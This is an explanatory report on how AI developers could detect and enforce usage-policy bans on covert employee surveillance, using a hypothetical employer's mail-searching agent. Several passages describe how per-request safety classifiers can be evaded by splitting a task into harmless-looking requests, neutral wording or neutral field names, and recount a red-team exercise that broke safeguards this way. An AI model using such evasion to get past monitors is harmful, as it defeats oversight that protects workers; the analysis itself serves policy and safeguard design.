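# Detecting and Enforcing AI Usage-Policy Violations in Workplace Deployments

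## Who can see how a workplace uses an AI model

Companies that make large AI models set rules for how customers may use them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, each publish these rules in a usage policy, which business customers accept as part of their contract. Both companies forbid certain ways of monitoring or profiling workers, such as tracking them without their consent.

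Such a rule is hard to enforce because the developer's customer is the employer, the conduct takes place inside the employer's own systems, and many business customers buy access on terms that stop the developer from keeping or reading what they send. The developer's options for detecting and responding to violations depend largely on who can see what, which is easiest to work out by following one request from end to end.

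A hypothetical firm with 2,000 staff, called the "example employer" from here on, has bought access to a developer's model and built an AI agent on it. The agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and lets it choose each next step, such as running a search or opening a file. The firm has connected the agent to company email and workplace chat. A manager in the security department sends the agent an instruction.

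### The path of a request

The instruction goes first to the employer's software, which adds standing instructions about the agent's job and a list of the tools it may use. The software then sends all of this to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The model replies with a request to search certain mailboxes. The employer's software runs the search and sends the messages it finds back to the model. This loop continues until the model produces a written answer, so a one-line instruction from the manager can lead to dozens of requests.

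In this set-up the developer receives only the messages that the agent retrieves and never holds the mail archive. Those messages have to reach the machine that runs the model, so the developer's computers handle what staff wrote, at least for the seconds that processing takes.

The employer can record all of this if it wants to. How much it gets without any effort depends on the product. With a ready-made workplace chat product, the employer's administrator may be able to read, export and delete what staff type and what comes back, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Enterprise, lets the employer pass chats, uploaded files and transcripts of agent sessions to outside security software, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* sets out. Anthropic offers no such export of prompts and responses for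 software that a customer builds on the API, so the example employer has whatever record its own software keeps. (Reading staff's chats with an AI model is monitoring too, but of a different sort: there the employer looks at how workers use AI, while the example employer uses AI to look at workers.)

The request may next pass through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft. The developer may then see almost nothing of how the model is used. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, AWS runs a copy of the developer's software in accounts that the developer cannot enter. Developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the models' answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its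 own rules or the developer's. For a few models, AWS also keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, the developer does not receive them.

A product's brand name doesn't reliably show which company handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the company that processes the data for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for one of two versions of Claude on Google Cloud. It lists Google for the other version. The example employer buys directly from the developer, except in cases about cloud providers.

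The model processes each request on the developer's machines. Business Standard lists several stages at which data may exist: during processing, in temporary logs or caches, in records for abuse monitoring and debugging, and sometimes in longer-term storage. Many business customers want as little of this as possible and negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. There are some exceptions, such as content that automated checks have flagged. Under ZDR, the developer's machines still process the text, and automated checks can still run during processing.

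Safety classifiers do that checking by automatically scoring prompts or responses for signs of forbidden use. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular types of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. When a classifier flags a possible violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering.

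The answer then appears on the manager's screen. Neither the developer nor the cloud provider can see what the manager does with it, such as filing it, calling someone into a meeting or ending someone's contract.

### Four parties, three of them under contract

Four parties have a stake in that request: the developer, the cloud provider if there is one, the employer, and the worker whose messages the agent reads. Contracts connect the first three, but the worker has a contract only with the employer.

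Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, which forms part of its commercial contract, the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic agrees to process personal data on the customer's documented instructions. The addendum's entry for the kinds of people whose data Anthropic will process reads "Determined by Customer". Anthropic has therefore agreed in advance to let the employer decide whose messages it processes.

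If a worker at the example employer suspects her employer of something and asks Anthropic what data it holds about her, Anthropic commits in the addendum to forward her request promptly to the customer, which is that same employer. Anthropic also promises to inform the customer if it concludes that one of the customer's instructions breaks data protection law. Both clauses are standard for data processors, and the employer is usually the right party to answer, but they mean that the ordinary privacy channels lead back to the employer.

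Even workers who use the AI product themselves can see little of how their workplace uses it. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not cover accounts provided by an employer and refers workers to the employer's policies. OpenAI likewise tells workers that its Terms of Use and Privacy Policy do not apply while they are signed in to a managed work account. A worker whose mail is searched by an AI agent may never have opened the product.

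She usually cannot see the request either. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 142 documents to examine how employers used digital technology against union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Many of its most important facts had come out through legal proceedings or company leaks, because employers often have neither a duty nor a reason to disclose such things. The researchers openly take the workers' side. They chose not to consider employers' statements, and the first author had helped to organise at Boston University. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's account of employers' motives, but it matters much less for the observation about where the documents came from.

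### One employer, two versions

In version A, someone has stolen customer data from the example employer, and part of the customer list has turned up for sale. The company has notified all staff that it may search work mail and chat in security investigations. The manager attaches the list and writes: "Find everyone who discussed the attached document in the past month. Show whom each of them wrote to most often, and rank them by how closely they were involved."

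In version B, the firm is secretly looking for union organisers and people who criticise management. The attachment is an anonymous leaflet about pay left in the canteen. The manager's instruction is identical.

Both versions have real counterparts. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team looks for leakers in roughly this way. The team feeds a news article into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and to employees' email and Slack, a workplace chat service. The system then suggests files or channels that contained the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether it has caught anyone. For version B, Reiber and colleagues describe leaked documents from 2020 about a tool Amazon used to rank stores of its grocery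 chain Whole Foods by their risk of unionising. The tool drew on data including staff turnover, calls to human resources and recorded safety violations. They also cite reports that Amazon monitored internal communications and spied on workers' private Facebook groups. None of this needed a language model, but a language model makes it possible to read thousands of messages with little effort.

The two requests are not always so alike. A careless manager in version B might type "find the union organisers", which a classifier built to detect such requests could easily catch. The leaflet is also a clue, but a weak one, because a leaflet that quotes confidential salary data could be the subject of an ordinary leak investigation. Mentions of the union are weak evidence too, since a human resources department preparing for negotiations will mention it often. A careful manager could avoid the word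 and ask for staff "at risk of disengagement".

Most of the evidence that distinguishes A from B is outside the text the developer sees. The monitoring notice and any record of staff consent are in the personnel department's files, and the purpose shows in how the firm uses the ranking. An employer could put some of this information in the agent's standing instructions, such as a statement that all staff have received notice. But the employer in version B could write the same statement, and the developer could not check it from the text.

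Local law matters too, and the request may not reveal which country the staff work in. In the United States, employers may not respond to a union drive by spying on pro-union employees, according to *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))*, guidance from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this law. The same law protects "other concerted activities", which can include complaints about management that workers pursue together, but an employee who complains alone is less likely to be protected. Version B could therefore be partly illegal and partly just a breach of the developer's rules.

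*Don't Pull The Tapes*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes an American company that reviewed archived video, saw two employees handing out union literature in break rooms, and disciplined them. The board found that reviewing this existing footage was unlawful surveillance of union activity. Mail archives raise a similar problem. An agent that searches for stolen customer data under version A will sooner or later find a thread about a union meeting. If the manager then asks who else is in that thread, the firm has moved to version B without changing the software.

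EU law puts trade union membership among the special categories of personal data, which get extra protection. Anthropic's addendum lists "None" for special categories, so an employer in the EU that ran version B would also be sending data that the contract does not provide for. The parties agree on that description at the start, but nothing in the addendum commits Anthropic to check the traffic against it.

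### What enforcement needs

To enforce its policy against the example employer, a developer needs a rule, a way to notice a breach, evidence, a sanction and an appeals process.

The rule binds the employer by contract. Judging how well its wording fits version B requires reading the policy texts.

Noticing Version B is harder. Anthropic's examples of classifiers steering an answer are spam and malware, where the text tends to reveal the harm, but the text in Version B does not. Some misuse also shows only across many requests, which is why Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then looks for account-level patterns in the summaries. A pattern might help here. A single search of a few mailboxes looks like an inquiry into an incident. The same search every Monday for a year looks less like one, although a badly run security department might also do that.

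Evidence means material that the developer can examine after the alarm and present to the customer, such as stored prompts and responses, the customer's own logs, or an outside document like a court filing. ZDR removes most of the stored text, and an employer that wants no record of version B can set its own software not to keep one. Anthropic's data addendum lets it keep customer data after a contract ends if it needs the data to combat harmful use, but this helps only if Anthropic had the data in the first place.

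Sanctions range from a warning to suspension or termination of the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The report doesn't break this total down by type of violation or customer, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has ever banned an employer for surveillance. Even so, this is more than developers used to publish. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites a review of 14 developers, of which ten disclosed some high-level details about enforcement and seven disclosed whether they give a justification when they enforce their policies.

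Appeals matter because automated detection makes mistakes, and a mistaken ban on a business affects everyone who works there. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, which complained publicly that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a web form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic restored the service and that the cause was apparently a false positive. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals with Anthropic and won 42,000, or about one in nine. Those appeals amounted to only 3.5% of the bans, so the success rate is not a reliable estimate of how many of the other bans were wrong.

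If a developer wrongly suspended the employer in version A, the firm could appeal and submit its monitoring notice and the record of the theft. The workers in version B have no similar way to appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, only someone logged in with the banned account can use its appeal form, and if a developer hasn't noticed anything, it has made no decision for the workers to contest.

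## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies forbid employers to do

Anthropic has told customers since at least 2023 not to track people without their consent. It has rewritten the rule several times, and the current wording explicitly covers analysis of stored data, which the example employer's agent does. OpenAI's rule, as the press quoted it in September 2025, depended on whether monitoring was authorised.

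### How Anthropic's tracking rule changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) contained two overlapping rules. It barred all users from targeting or tracking a person's location, behaviour or communication without consent. It also barred businesses from covert surveillance, which included gathering information on a group to report on its members' identity. That comes close to describing version B.

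Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June 2024, no longer included the business rule. It prohibited tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes the same phrase from the policy as it stood in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, has a longer list: physical location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications and associations. Nobody may target or track a person by monitoring any of these without that person's consent, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". (Emotional state has dropped off this list, but a separate clause covers it.)

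Both additions apply to the manager's instruction. Asking whom each employee wrote to most often is asking about associations. The agent also searches a month of old mail. Under the earlier wording, an employer could have argued that "tracking" meant following someone in real time and didn't include searching an archive, but the new wording rules out that argument.

It is less clear that Anthropic meant to change what the policy forbids. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as clarification, prompted partly by surveillance misuse the company had described in a threat report a month earlier. By that account, Anthropic already forbade this kind of archive search. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, points out that explicit wording still matters because a client or a firm's own lawyers can now cite it against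 the team.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have had employers in mind when it wrote its surveillance rules. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, links the surveillance changes to Anthropic's statement that it had seen growing efforts to target political dissidents. The surveillance section doesn't mention employers, and the examples in the tracking clause are facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. But the clause protects "a person", which includes an employee.

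It also applies to employers who have never dealt with Anthropic. The policy binds customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of products that contain Claude. Both a firm that buys monitoring software built on Claude and the software's maker therefore have to follow the rule. Customers are also responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, so the example employer would be responsible if its agent opened a thread about a union meeting while looking for stolen data.

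### The other clauses, and what would prove a breach

An employer could break several other rules in the same policy. For each rule, the table gives the fact that would prove a breach and whether the developer could expect to find that fact in a prompt, which here includes the messages the agent retrieves. Every row except the last is from Anthropic's current policy.

| Forbidden conduct | Fact that would prove a breach | Could it appear in a prompt? |
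|---|---|---|
| Tracking a person's communications or associations without consent | The person did not consent | Rarely. The search is visible, but consent records are in the personnel files |
| Building or improving tools designed for forbidden surveillance | What the tool is for | Often, if a programmer describes the tool to the model |
| Identifying people from anonymous activity, or compiling dossiers, in order to intimidate, surveil or harm them | The employer's purpose | Only if the manager states it or the attachment suggests it |
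| Scoring people on trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | Staff had neither | The scoring could; the missing notice could not |
| Building or supporting systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | The inference, and the lack of such a reason | The inference usually; the reason only if someone gives it |
| Acting on AI recommendations about hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal without human review and disclosure | Nobody qualified reviewed the recommendation, or nobody told the worker | Rarely. Both steps come after the answer |
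| Breaking applicable law | Where the staff work, and what the employer did | Partly |
| Unauthorised monitoring of individuals (OpenAI, September 2025) | Nobody entitled to authorise it did so | Rarely |

The emotion clause is probably the easiest to enforce, because a request to rate how angry each employee sounds is obvious from its wording. When Anthropic added the clause, *Updating our usage policy* gave interrogation as its example. The 2024 version had no exceptions. The current version has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which match those in the EU's ban on emotion detection at work, as the European Commission's *Recital 44* describes it. A manager could still evade the clause by asking which staff are "at risk of disengagement", which could refer to their feelings or to who is likely to resign.

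The clause on building tools gives Anthropic a chance to act before anyone's mail reaches the model, because a programmer who uses Claude to write a monitoring agent has to explain what the agent should do. But "find who discussed this document and rank them" describes version A and version B equally well. The clause is more useful against products with a single purpose, such as a dashboard that estimates how likely each employee is to join a union.

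The only clause that mentions trade unions forbids systems that infer union membership, among other things, from biometric data such as faces. It doesn't cover version B, because the example employer's agent works from messages. Anthropic's help-centre page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026) comes closer to covering it. The page forbids using agents for any profiling of people by "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", with no exception for consent. Union membership would probably count as a sensitive characteristic, although the page doesn't define the term.

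### Version B breaks several rules, and version A may break one

Nobody has agreed to the secret search in version B, so it breaks the tracking rule on almost any reading.

The clause on anonymous activity fits even better, because the manager wants to find out who left the unsigned leaflet in order to watch them or do something worse. This clause doesn't depend on consent, so the firm couldn't defend itself with a signed consent form. However, Anthropic would have to show the manager's purpose, which the manager hasn't written down.

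Version A shows how much the clause depends on purpose. The thief is anonymous too, and the firm wants to identify them and presumably dismiss them, which is certainly harm from the thief's point of view. Anthropic surely doesn't mean to protect thieves from this, but the clause has no exception for deserved harm. If the firm then asks the agent to recommend suspects for the police to investigate, it comes close to another ban, on using Claude to suggest decisions in law enforcement.

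The tracking rule is the bigger problem for version A, because the firm gave notice but didn't ask staff to agree. If the rule requires actual consent, a company trying to find out who is stealing its data would need consent from everyone it tracks, including the thief.

### Does a notice in the staff handbook count as consent?

The case for a strict reading starts with the wording. Tracking is forbidden without the person's "consent". Scoring people on trustworthiness, a few lines further down, is forbidden "without notification or their consent". Anthropic evidently knew how to make notice sufficient, and for tracking it didn't. (In 2024 it banned such scoring outright, so somebody has since thought about what notice should permit.)

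A handbook notice also takes effect without staff doing anything, and those who object may have no option except to leave. European lawmakers cited the "imbalance of power" at work as a reason for their emotion-detection ban, and the same imbalance makes it doubtful that an employee's silence means agreement.

The policy also offers support for the lenient reading. Anthropic permits tracking "that individuals have agreed to" and gives the example of anti-money-laundering screening on a financial account. Customers accept that screening as part of the bank's terms, and a customer who refuses is unlikely to get an account. If this counts as agreement, a monitoring clause in a signed employment contract presumably does too. An unsigned handbook is weaker evidence of agreement, though many firms ask new staff to confirm that they have read it.

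The help-centre page on agents forbids using them to monitor people's online activities, behaviours or movements "without notification or consent", which on a natural reading means that notice alone is enough. An employer that followed this advice in version A would have a fair complaint if Anthropic then suspended it. But the page predates the November revision, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which first announced the guidance, describes it as a supplement that does not supersede the policy. The policy should therefore take precedence where the two conflict.

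The tracking clause mentions only consent. Cornelißen, however, advises product teams that any feature which analyses staff communications person by person needs either consent or another legal basis, which would suit employers because they could rely on whatever local law permits.

The text seems to support the strict reading better, but that reading would forbid ordinary leak investigations at any firm that hadn't collected signatures first, which Anthropic probably doesn't want. Anthropic would most likely accept a signed contract clause and would not pursue a firm that gave clear notice of a limited kind of search.

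Even on the lenient reading, agreement covers only what the notice describes. A notice about security investigations doesn't cover a search for people who criticise management, so version B still breaks the tracking rule. But a well-advised employer could write a broader notice, for instance one saying it may analyse all communications for any business purpose. If that counts as consent, one sentence in a handbook would be enough for the employer in version B to satisfy the tracking rule, and Anthropic would have to rely on the clauses that require proof of a purpose or a breach of law.

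Neither reading works well for outsiders, because the mailboxes also contain messages from customers, suppliers and relatives who have never seen the handbook. A list of the people each employee wrote to most often will include some of these outsiders.

### When the ranking affects someone's job

In 2023 Anthropic banned businesses from using its models for automated employment decisions. By 2024 it allowed this use if a qualified professional reviewed the result. In August 2025 it announced that its requirements for high-risk uses, including employment, applied only to consumer-facing model output, not to dealings between businesses. An employer could reasonably have concluded that the requirements did not cover a ranking for internal use.

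Anthropic's current requirements apply to anyone who uses its products to make a recommendation in one of 11 areas. One of these is employment, which includes evaluating a worker's performance or behaviour, discipline and dismissal. Before the firm acts on a recommendation, someone with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. The firm must also clearly tell the affected person that it used AI, though it needn't name Claude.

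The disclosure duty looks wider than before. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* notes that the previous version required disclosure when outputs went directly to individuals. The example employer's ranking goes to a manager, so the old duty might never have applied. Under the new wording, if the firm disciplines an employee based on an AI recommendation, it has to tell that employee it did so. In version B this would expose the secret search, though an employer willing to run such a search probably won't comply. At an honest employer, the disclosure would at least let staff ask about the recommendation.

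Anthropic's requirements exclude internal research, summarisation and analysis that "is not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered", which gives the manager a way around them. He could argue that the agent only found and sorted messages, and that he alone decided what to do about them. The requirements would clearly cover asking the agent whom to dismiss. The policy doesn't settle whether they also cover asking it to rank people by how closely they were involved.

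Human review wouldn't protect the union organisers, because its purpose is to catch mistakes. A manager who checks the list carefully, removes two people the agent included by mistake and dismisses the rest has met the review requirement, though not the other rules.

### Permitted uses and exceptions

The surveillance section allows tracking that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research by courts and law enforcement agencies. It gives fraud detection as an example of tracking that people have agreed to, so an employer has no separate exemption for searching staff mail for expense fraud. Business Today instead lists fraud monitoring as a permitted use alongside consent-based tracking.

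"Authorised security research" more naturally means research into the security of computer systems, so it probably doesn't cover version A. The policy's section on computer systems doesn't help workers either, because it forbids tools that intercept communications without the system owner's authorisation, and a company normally owns its mail server.

The exemption for aggregated analysis could be large. The Whole Foods tool described earlier ranked stores by their risk of unionising. A language model could produce a similar ranking from each store's messages without naming anyone. Cornelißen regards aggregated analysis without reference to individuals as unproblematic. Anthropic requires that none of the permitted activities serve the purposes that the section forbids. Those purposes mostly concern individuals, so a store-level ranking might comply until the company used it to decide whose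 messages to read. For a store with six employees, though, a store-level result is close to a result about individuals.

Anthropic can also vary its rules by contract, but only for governments. The policy allows it to tailor restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges the safeguards adequate. According to the help-centre page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026), Anthropic may let carefully selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but the bans on domestic surveillance and censorship still apply. Anthropic considers, among other things, an agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company and how much democratic oversight it has.

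A private firm like the example employer can't use this route. A government department that wanted to monitor its own staff probably couldn't either, since watching employees at home is not foreign intelligence. It is unclear whether such monitoring counts as "domestic surveillance". The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had not precisely defined the term, and that US officials complained that the company could apply the rule selectively.

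### OpenAI's rule on "unauthorized" monitoring

In September 2025, OpenAI's usage policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", according to Gizmodo, citing Semafor. The Decoder gave the wording as "unauthorized surveillance". Both outlets were comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on police work, and both thought OpenAI's rules left room for monitoring that the law allows.

In a workplace, it is unclear who can give the authorisation. If management can, both versions of the example employer are authorised, and the rule prohibits only what a manager does without permission, such as reading an ex-partner's mail. If authorisation has to come from the law, version A is probably authorised in the United States and a search for union organisers isn't, though a search for one isolated critic might be. If it has to come from the person whose messages the agent reads, the rule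 is about as strict as Anthropic's.

OpenAI probably wouldn't choose the strictest of these. It has reportedly searched for leakers itself, so it is unlikely to think that its rule forbids version A.

### What the developer can do about a breach

Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer, slow down or cap its requests, or limit, suspend or terminate its access. Automatic safeguards can also block or limit a response while the customer is using the model. *Universal Usage Standards*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, also mentions changing responses, which corresponds to the steering described earlier. According to Anthropic, a block doesn't by itself show that the customer broke the policy.

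Anthropic has lowered its threshold for sanctions. In 2023 it could act if it "discovered" a violation, and in 2024 if it "learned" of one. Now it is enough if "we suspect that you may have violated" the policy. This matters for version B, where a violation is hard to prove from the text. A customer could once have argued that a search repeated every Monday proved nothing, but Anthropic could now answer that it doesn't need proof. The same search would look just as suspicious at an innocent firm, so the lower threshold also exposes version A to sanctions.

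Anthropic isn't obliged to take any of these measures, and the policy doesn't specify which breach leads to which sanction. Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but makes no similar commitment to tell regulators or the people being watched about unlawful surveillance. If Anthropic terminated the employer's account in version B, the staff might never learn why the agent had disappeared. The employer would be barred from returning through another account, but it could switch to another developer.

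Marks & Clerk doubts that contract terms are a sufficient remedy and asks how Anthropic's safety teams could act on them in practice. One possible answer is to ask the customer. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, its contract for schools, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. If a school ran version B on its teachers, Anthropic could ask for the monitoring notice and the record of consent, which don't appear in a prompt. But Anthropic would first need some reason to ask, and it would have to rely on the school for the answer.

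## Zero data retention and checks on one request at a time

Anthropic needs a reason to suspect an employer before it can ask to see the employer's monitoring notice. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the obvious source, a record of what the employer sent, mostly doesn't exist. Automated checks can examine each request only once, while the model is processing it, and afterwards the developer has only a few traces as evidence.

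### What Anthropic stops storing

Anthropic calls its standard zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement "Legacy ZDR", to distinguish it from a newer one that puts logs in the customer's own storage. A customer has to request Legacy ZDR from the sales team. Anthropic switches it on for one organisation at a time, so a firm that opens a second account has no ZDR there until it asks again.

The arrangement covers the ordinary API. The example employer's agent uses that API, so the arrangement would cover both the manager's instruction and the mail the agent retrieves. It also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when programmers use it with the company's API keys. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has a separate ZDR offering.

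Much else falls outside it:

| Service or data | What Anthropic keeps despite Legacy ZDR |
|---|---|
| Chats in the Claude Enterprise app | The chats, for the period the employer sets |
| Batch processing (many requests submitted as one job) | Job data, for 29 days |
| Files uploaded for repeated use | The files, until they expire or the customer deletes them |
| Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers | Working data, for up to 30 days |
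| Managed Agents (agents that Anthropic hosts) | Transcripts, until the customer deletes them |
| Covered Models (Anthropic's most capable models) | Data for 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
| Content that automated safety systems flag | Prompts and responses, for up to two years |

If a firm with ZDR uses an ineligible feature, the request usually goes through without a warning, and the data follows that feature's own retention rule. An employer that submitted a month of staff mail as a batch job would leave a copy with Anthropic for 29 days. Anthropic also warns that ZDR does not apply when a programmer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, which can happen by accident. The programmer who builds the agent in version B could leave a description of it on Anthropic's servers this way, although someone at Anthropic would still need a reason to look.

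The last row of the table matters most for enforcement. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, whatever the contract says about ZDR, which is long enough for a slow investigation. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy. From these results, Anthropic can see that an account has triggered a classifier, and presumably how often, but not the text itself.

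### OpenAI keeps less of what it flags

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs under either ZDR or a looser option called Modified Abuse Monitoring. The looser option lets customers use features that need storage, while ZDR also turns off optional response storage. As at Anthropic, some features store data anyway.

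Under either option, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for making sure its users follow the usage policy. This is reasonable when the risk is a rogue employee, but in version B it makes the employer responsible for policing itself.

OpenAI's standing exception for flagged content is much narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for a person to review, even under ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to report such material. For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI's staff get a limited signal about the type of activity and cannot read the prompt.

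OpenAI has a stronger power, which it calls Safety Retention. It can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so the employer in version B could stop the searches or move them to another developer before OpenAI kept any messages. A secret search for union organisers also may not count as "severe risk activity", since the phrase seems better suited to weapons or large cyberattacks.

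### Account data and usage volumes

ZDR applies to content, but a developer still needs to know who its customers are and what to charge them. OpenAI's rules on where it stores data exclude account details, profiles of staff who use the service directly, usage statistics, bills and support requests from customer content. Anthropic similarly exempts Claude Code usage statistics if the customer has turned on logging for them.

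These figures can show that something unusual happened. Among other warning signs, Anthropic looks for spikes in an account's activity compared with typical use. If the example employer normally sends 5,000 requests a day and one Monday sends 20,000, Anthropic could notice. But an investigation into stolen data or the launch of a customer-service bot would produce the same spike. Usage figures are more useful for checking a suspicion that arose elsewhere. If a leaked memo described a firm's search of all staff mail on 3 March, a spike on that date would support that account.

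OpenAI's list also includes the "structured output schema", a customer's template for the format of the model's answer, including the name of each field. Anthropic also stores schemas under ZDR, for up to 24 hours after the last use. If an employer named a field "union_sympathy", the schema would reveal its purpose and would still be stored after the answer was gone. But neither company describes searching schemas for misuse, and a careful employer would hide the purpose by using a neutral field name such as "score".

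### Why customers want ZDR

Most organisations that ask for ZDR do so for reasons other than hiding something. Law firms have to protect legal privilege, the rule that generally keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of court. Clients can lose that protection if the material reaches outsiders. Courts would have to decide whether a copy in an AI developer's logs counts, and firms don't want that decided in a case involving their own client. Banks have a similar problem in countries where disclosing a customer's affairs is a crime. If the developer's staff can open stored prompts, the bank has to work out whether it has disclosed customer information.

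Retention creates a risk for everyone, because a hacker could steal any stored copy or a court could order the developer to hand it over. OpenAI reports that many organisations find mandatory retention incompatible with their security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve, and mentions financial records, health data and confidential business plans. The complaint is plausible, although OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress it because it was advertising its own alternative to retention at the time.

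Data retention can be compatible with medical privacy law, at least in the United States, which weakens the case for ZDR based on patient data. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for customers bound by HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and allows Anthropic to retain data. Anthropic tells customers with patient data to use this arrangement and says they don't need ZDR as well. A hospital may still prefer that Anthropic keep no copy of its data.

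ZDR can both help and harm workers. The example employer's agent reads messages about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and staff have good reason not to want another company to store those messages. ZDR protects staff from this in both versions, but in version B it also deletes the best evidence of what their employer did.

### How a classifier screens one request

When a request arrives, a classifier scores the text for one type of harm. The developer's system flags the request, steers the answer or blocks it only if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent requests, so the developer has to choose a balance.

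A single request can contain more than the name suggests. In the ordinary API, the customer's software sends the whole conversation again at every step. By the time the agent writes its ranking, the request usually includes the manager's instruction, the attached leaflet and the messages the agent has found. A classifier therefore has a good view of one search. What it lacks is last Monday's search, because OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers, as OpenAI describes them, assess each interaction separately. (Both developers have since built ways to look for patterns across requests, which involve keeping the text somewhere.)

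An employer can exploit this by splitting up the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives an example from cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on software. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, and in ten of these they had divided the task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Only four of the ten led to a working attack, and all four needed help from a second, weaker model.

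Splitting a task into separate requests would probably work better for surveillance than for a cyberattack, because the results are easier to combine. The testers struggled to put the pieces of a cyberattack together, which is the hard part. The employer in version B could ask for a neutral summary of each mailbox in a separate request, then count the mentions of the leaflet in a spreadsheet.

### Why most flags would be wrong

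Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. In an invented example, one request in 10,000 is prohibited employee surveillance, and the classifier catches 20% of those requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 requests, one is prohibited, and the classifier catches it a fifth of the time, which gives 0.2 correct flags on average. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999, which gives about 100 false flags. Only about 0.2% of flags are therefore correct (0.2 divided by 100.2). A reviewer would have to read about 500 flagged requests to find one violation, and would never see four out of five violations.

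Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Invented scenario | Correct flags per 10,000 requests | False flags per 10,000 requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2% |
| The classifier catches every violation | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| It wrongly flags only one innocent request in 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| One request in 100 is prohibited | 20 | 99 | 17% |

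Catching every violation barely helps, because false flags still far outnumber correct ones. Reducing false flags helps far more, but that is hard when the harm looks so much like ordinary security work. The last row suggests an easier approach: running the classifier only where surveillance is more common, such as on customers that sell workplace monitoring software. That would miss the example employer, which looks like any other firm with 2,000 staff.

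False flags also do more harm under ZDR than elsewhere. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, so with these numbers it could store about 1% of the innocent requests from customers who had paid for privacy. OpenAI avoids this by keeping no text, but its staff then can't tell the one correct flag from the 500 or so false ones without asking the customer. Anthropic's policy lets it act on a suspected violation, but a flag with a 0.2% chance of being right is very weak grounds for suspicion.

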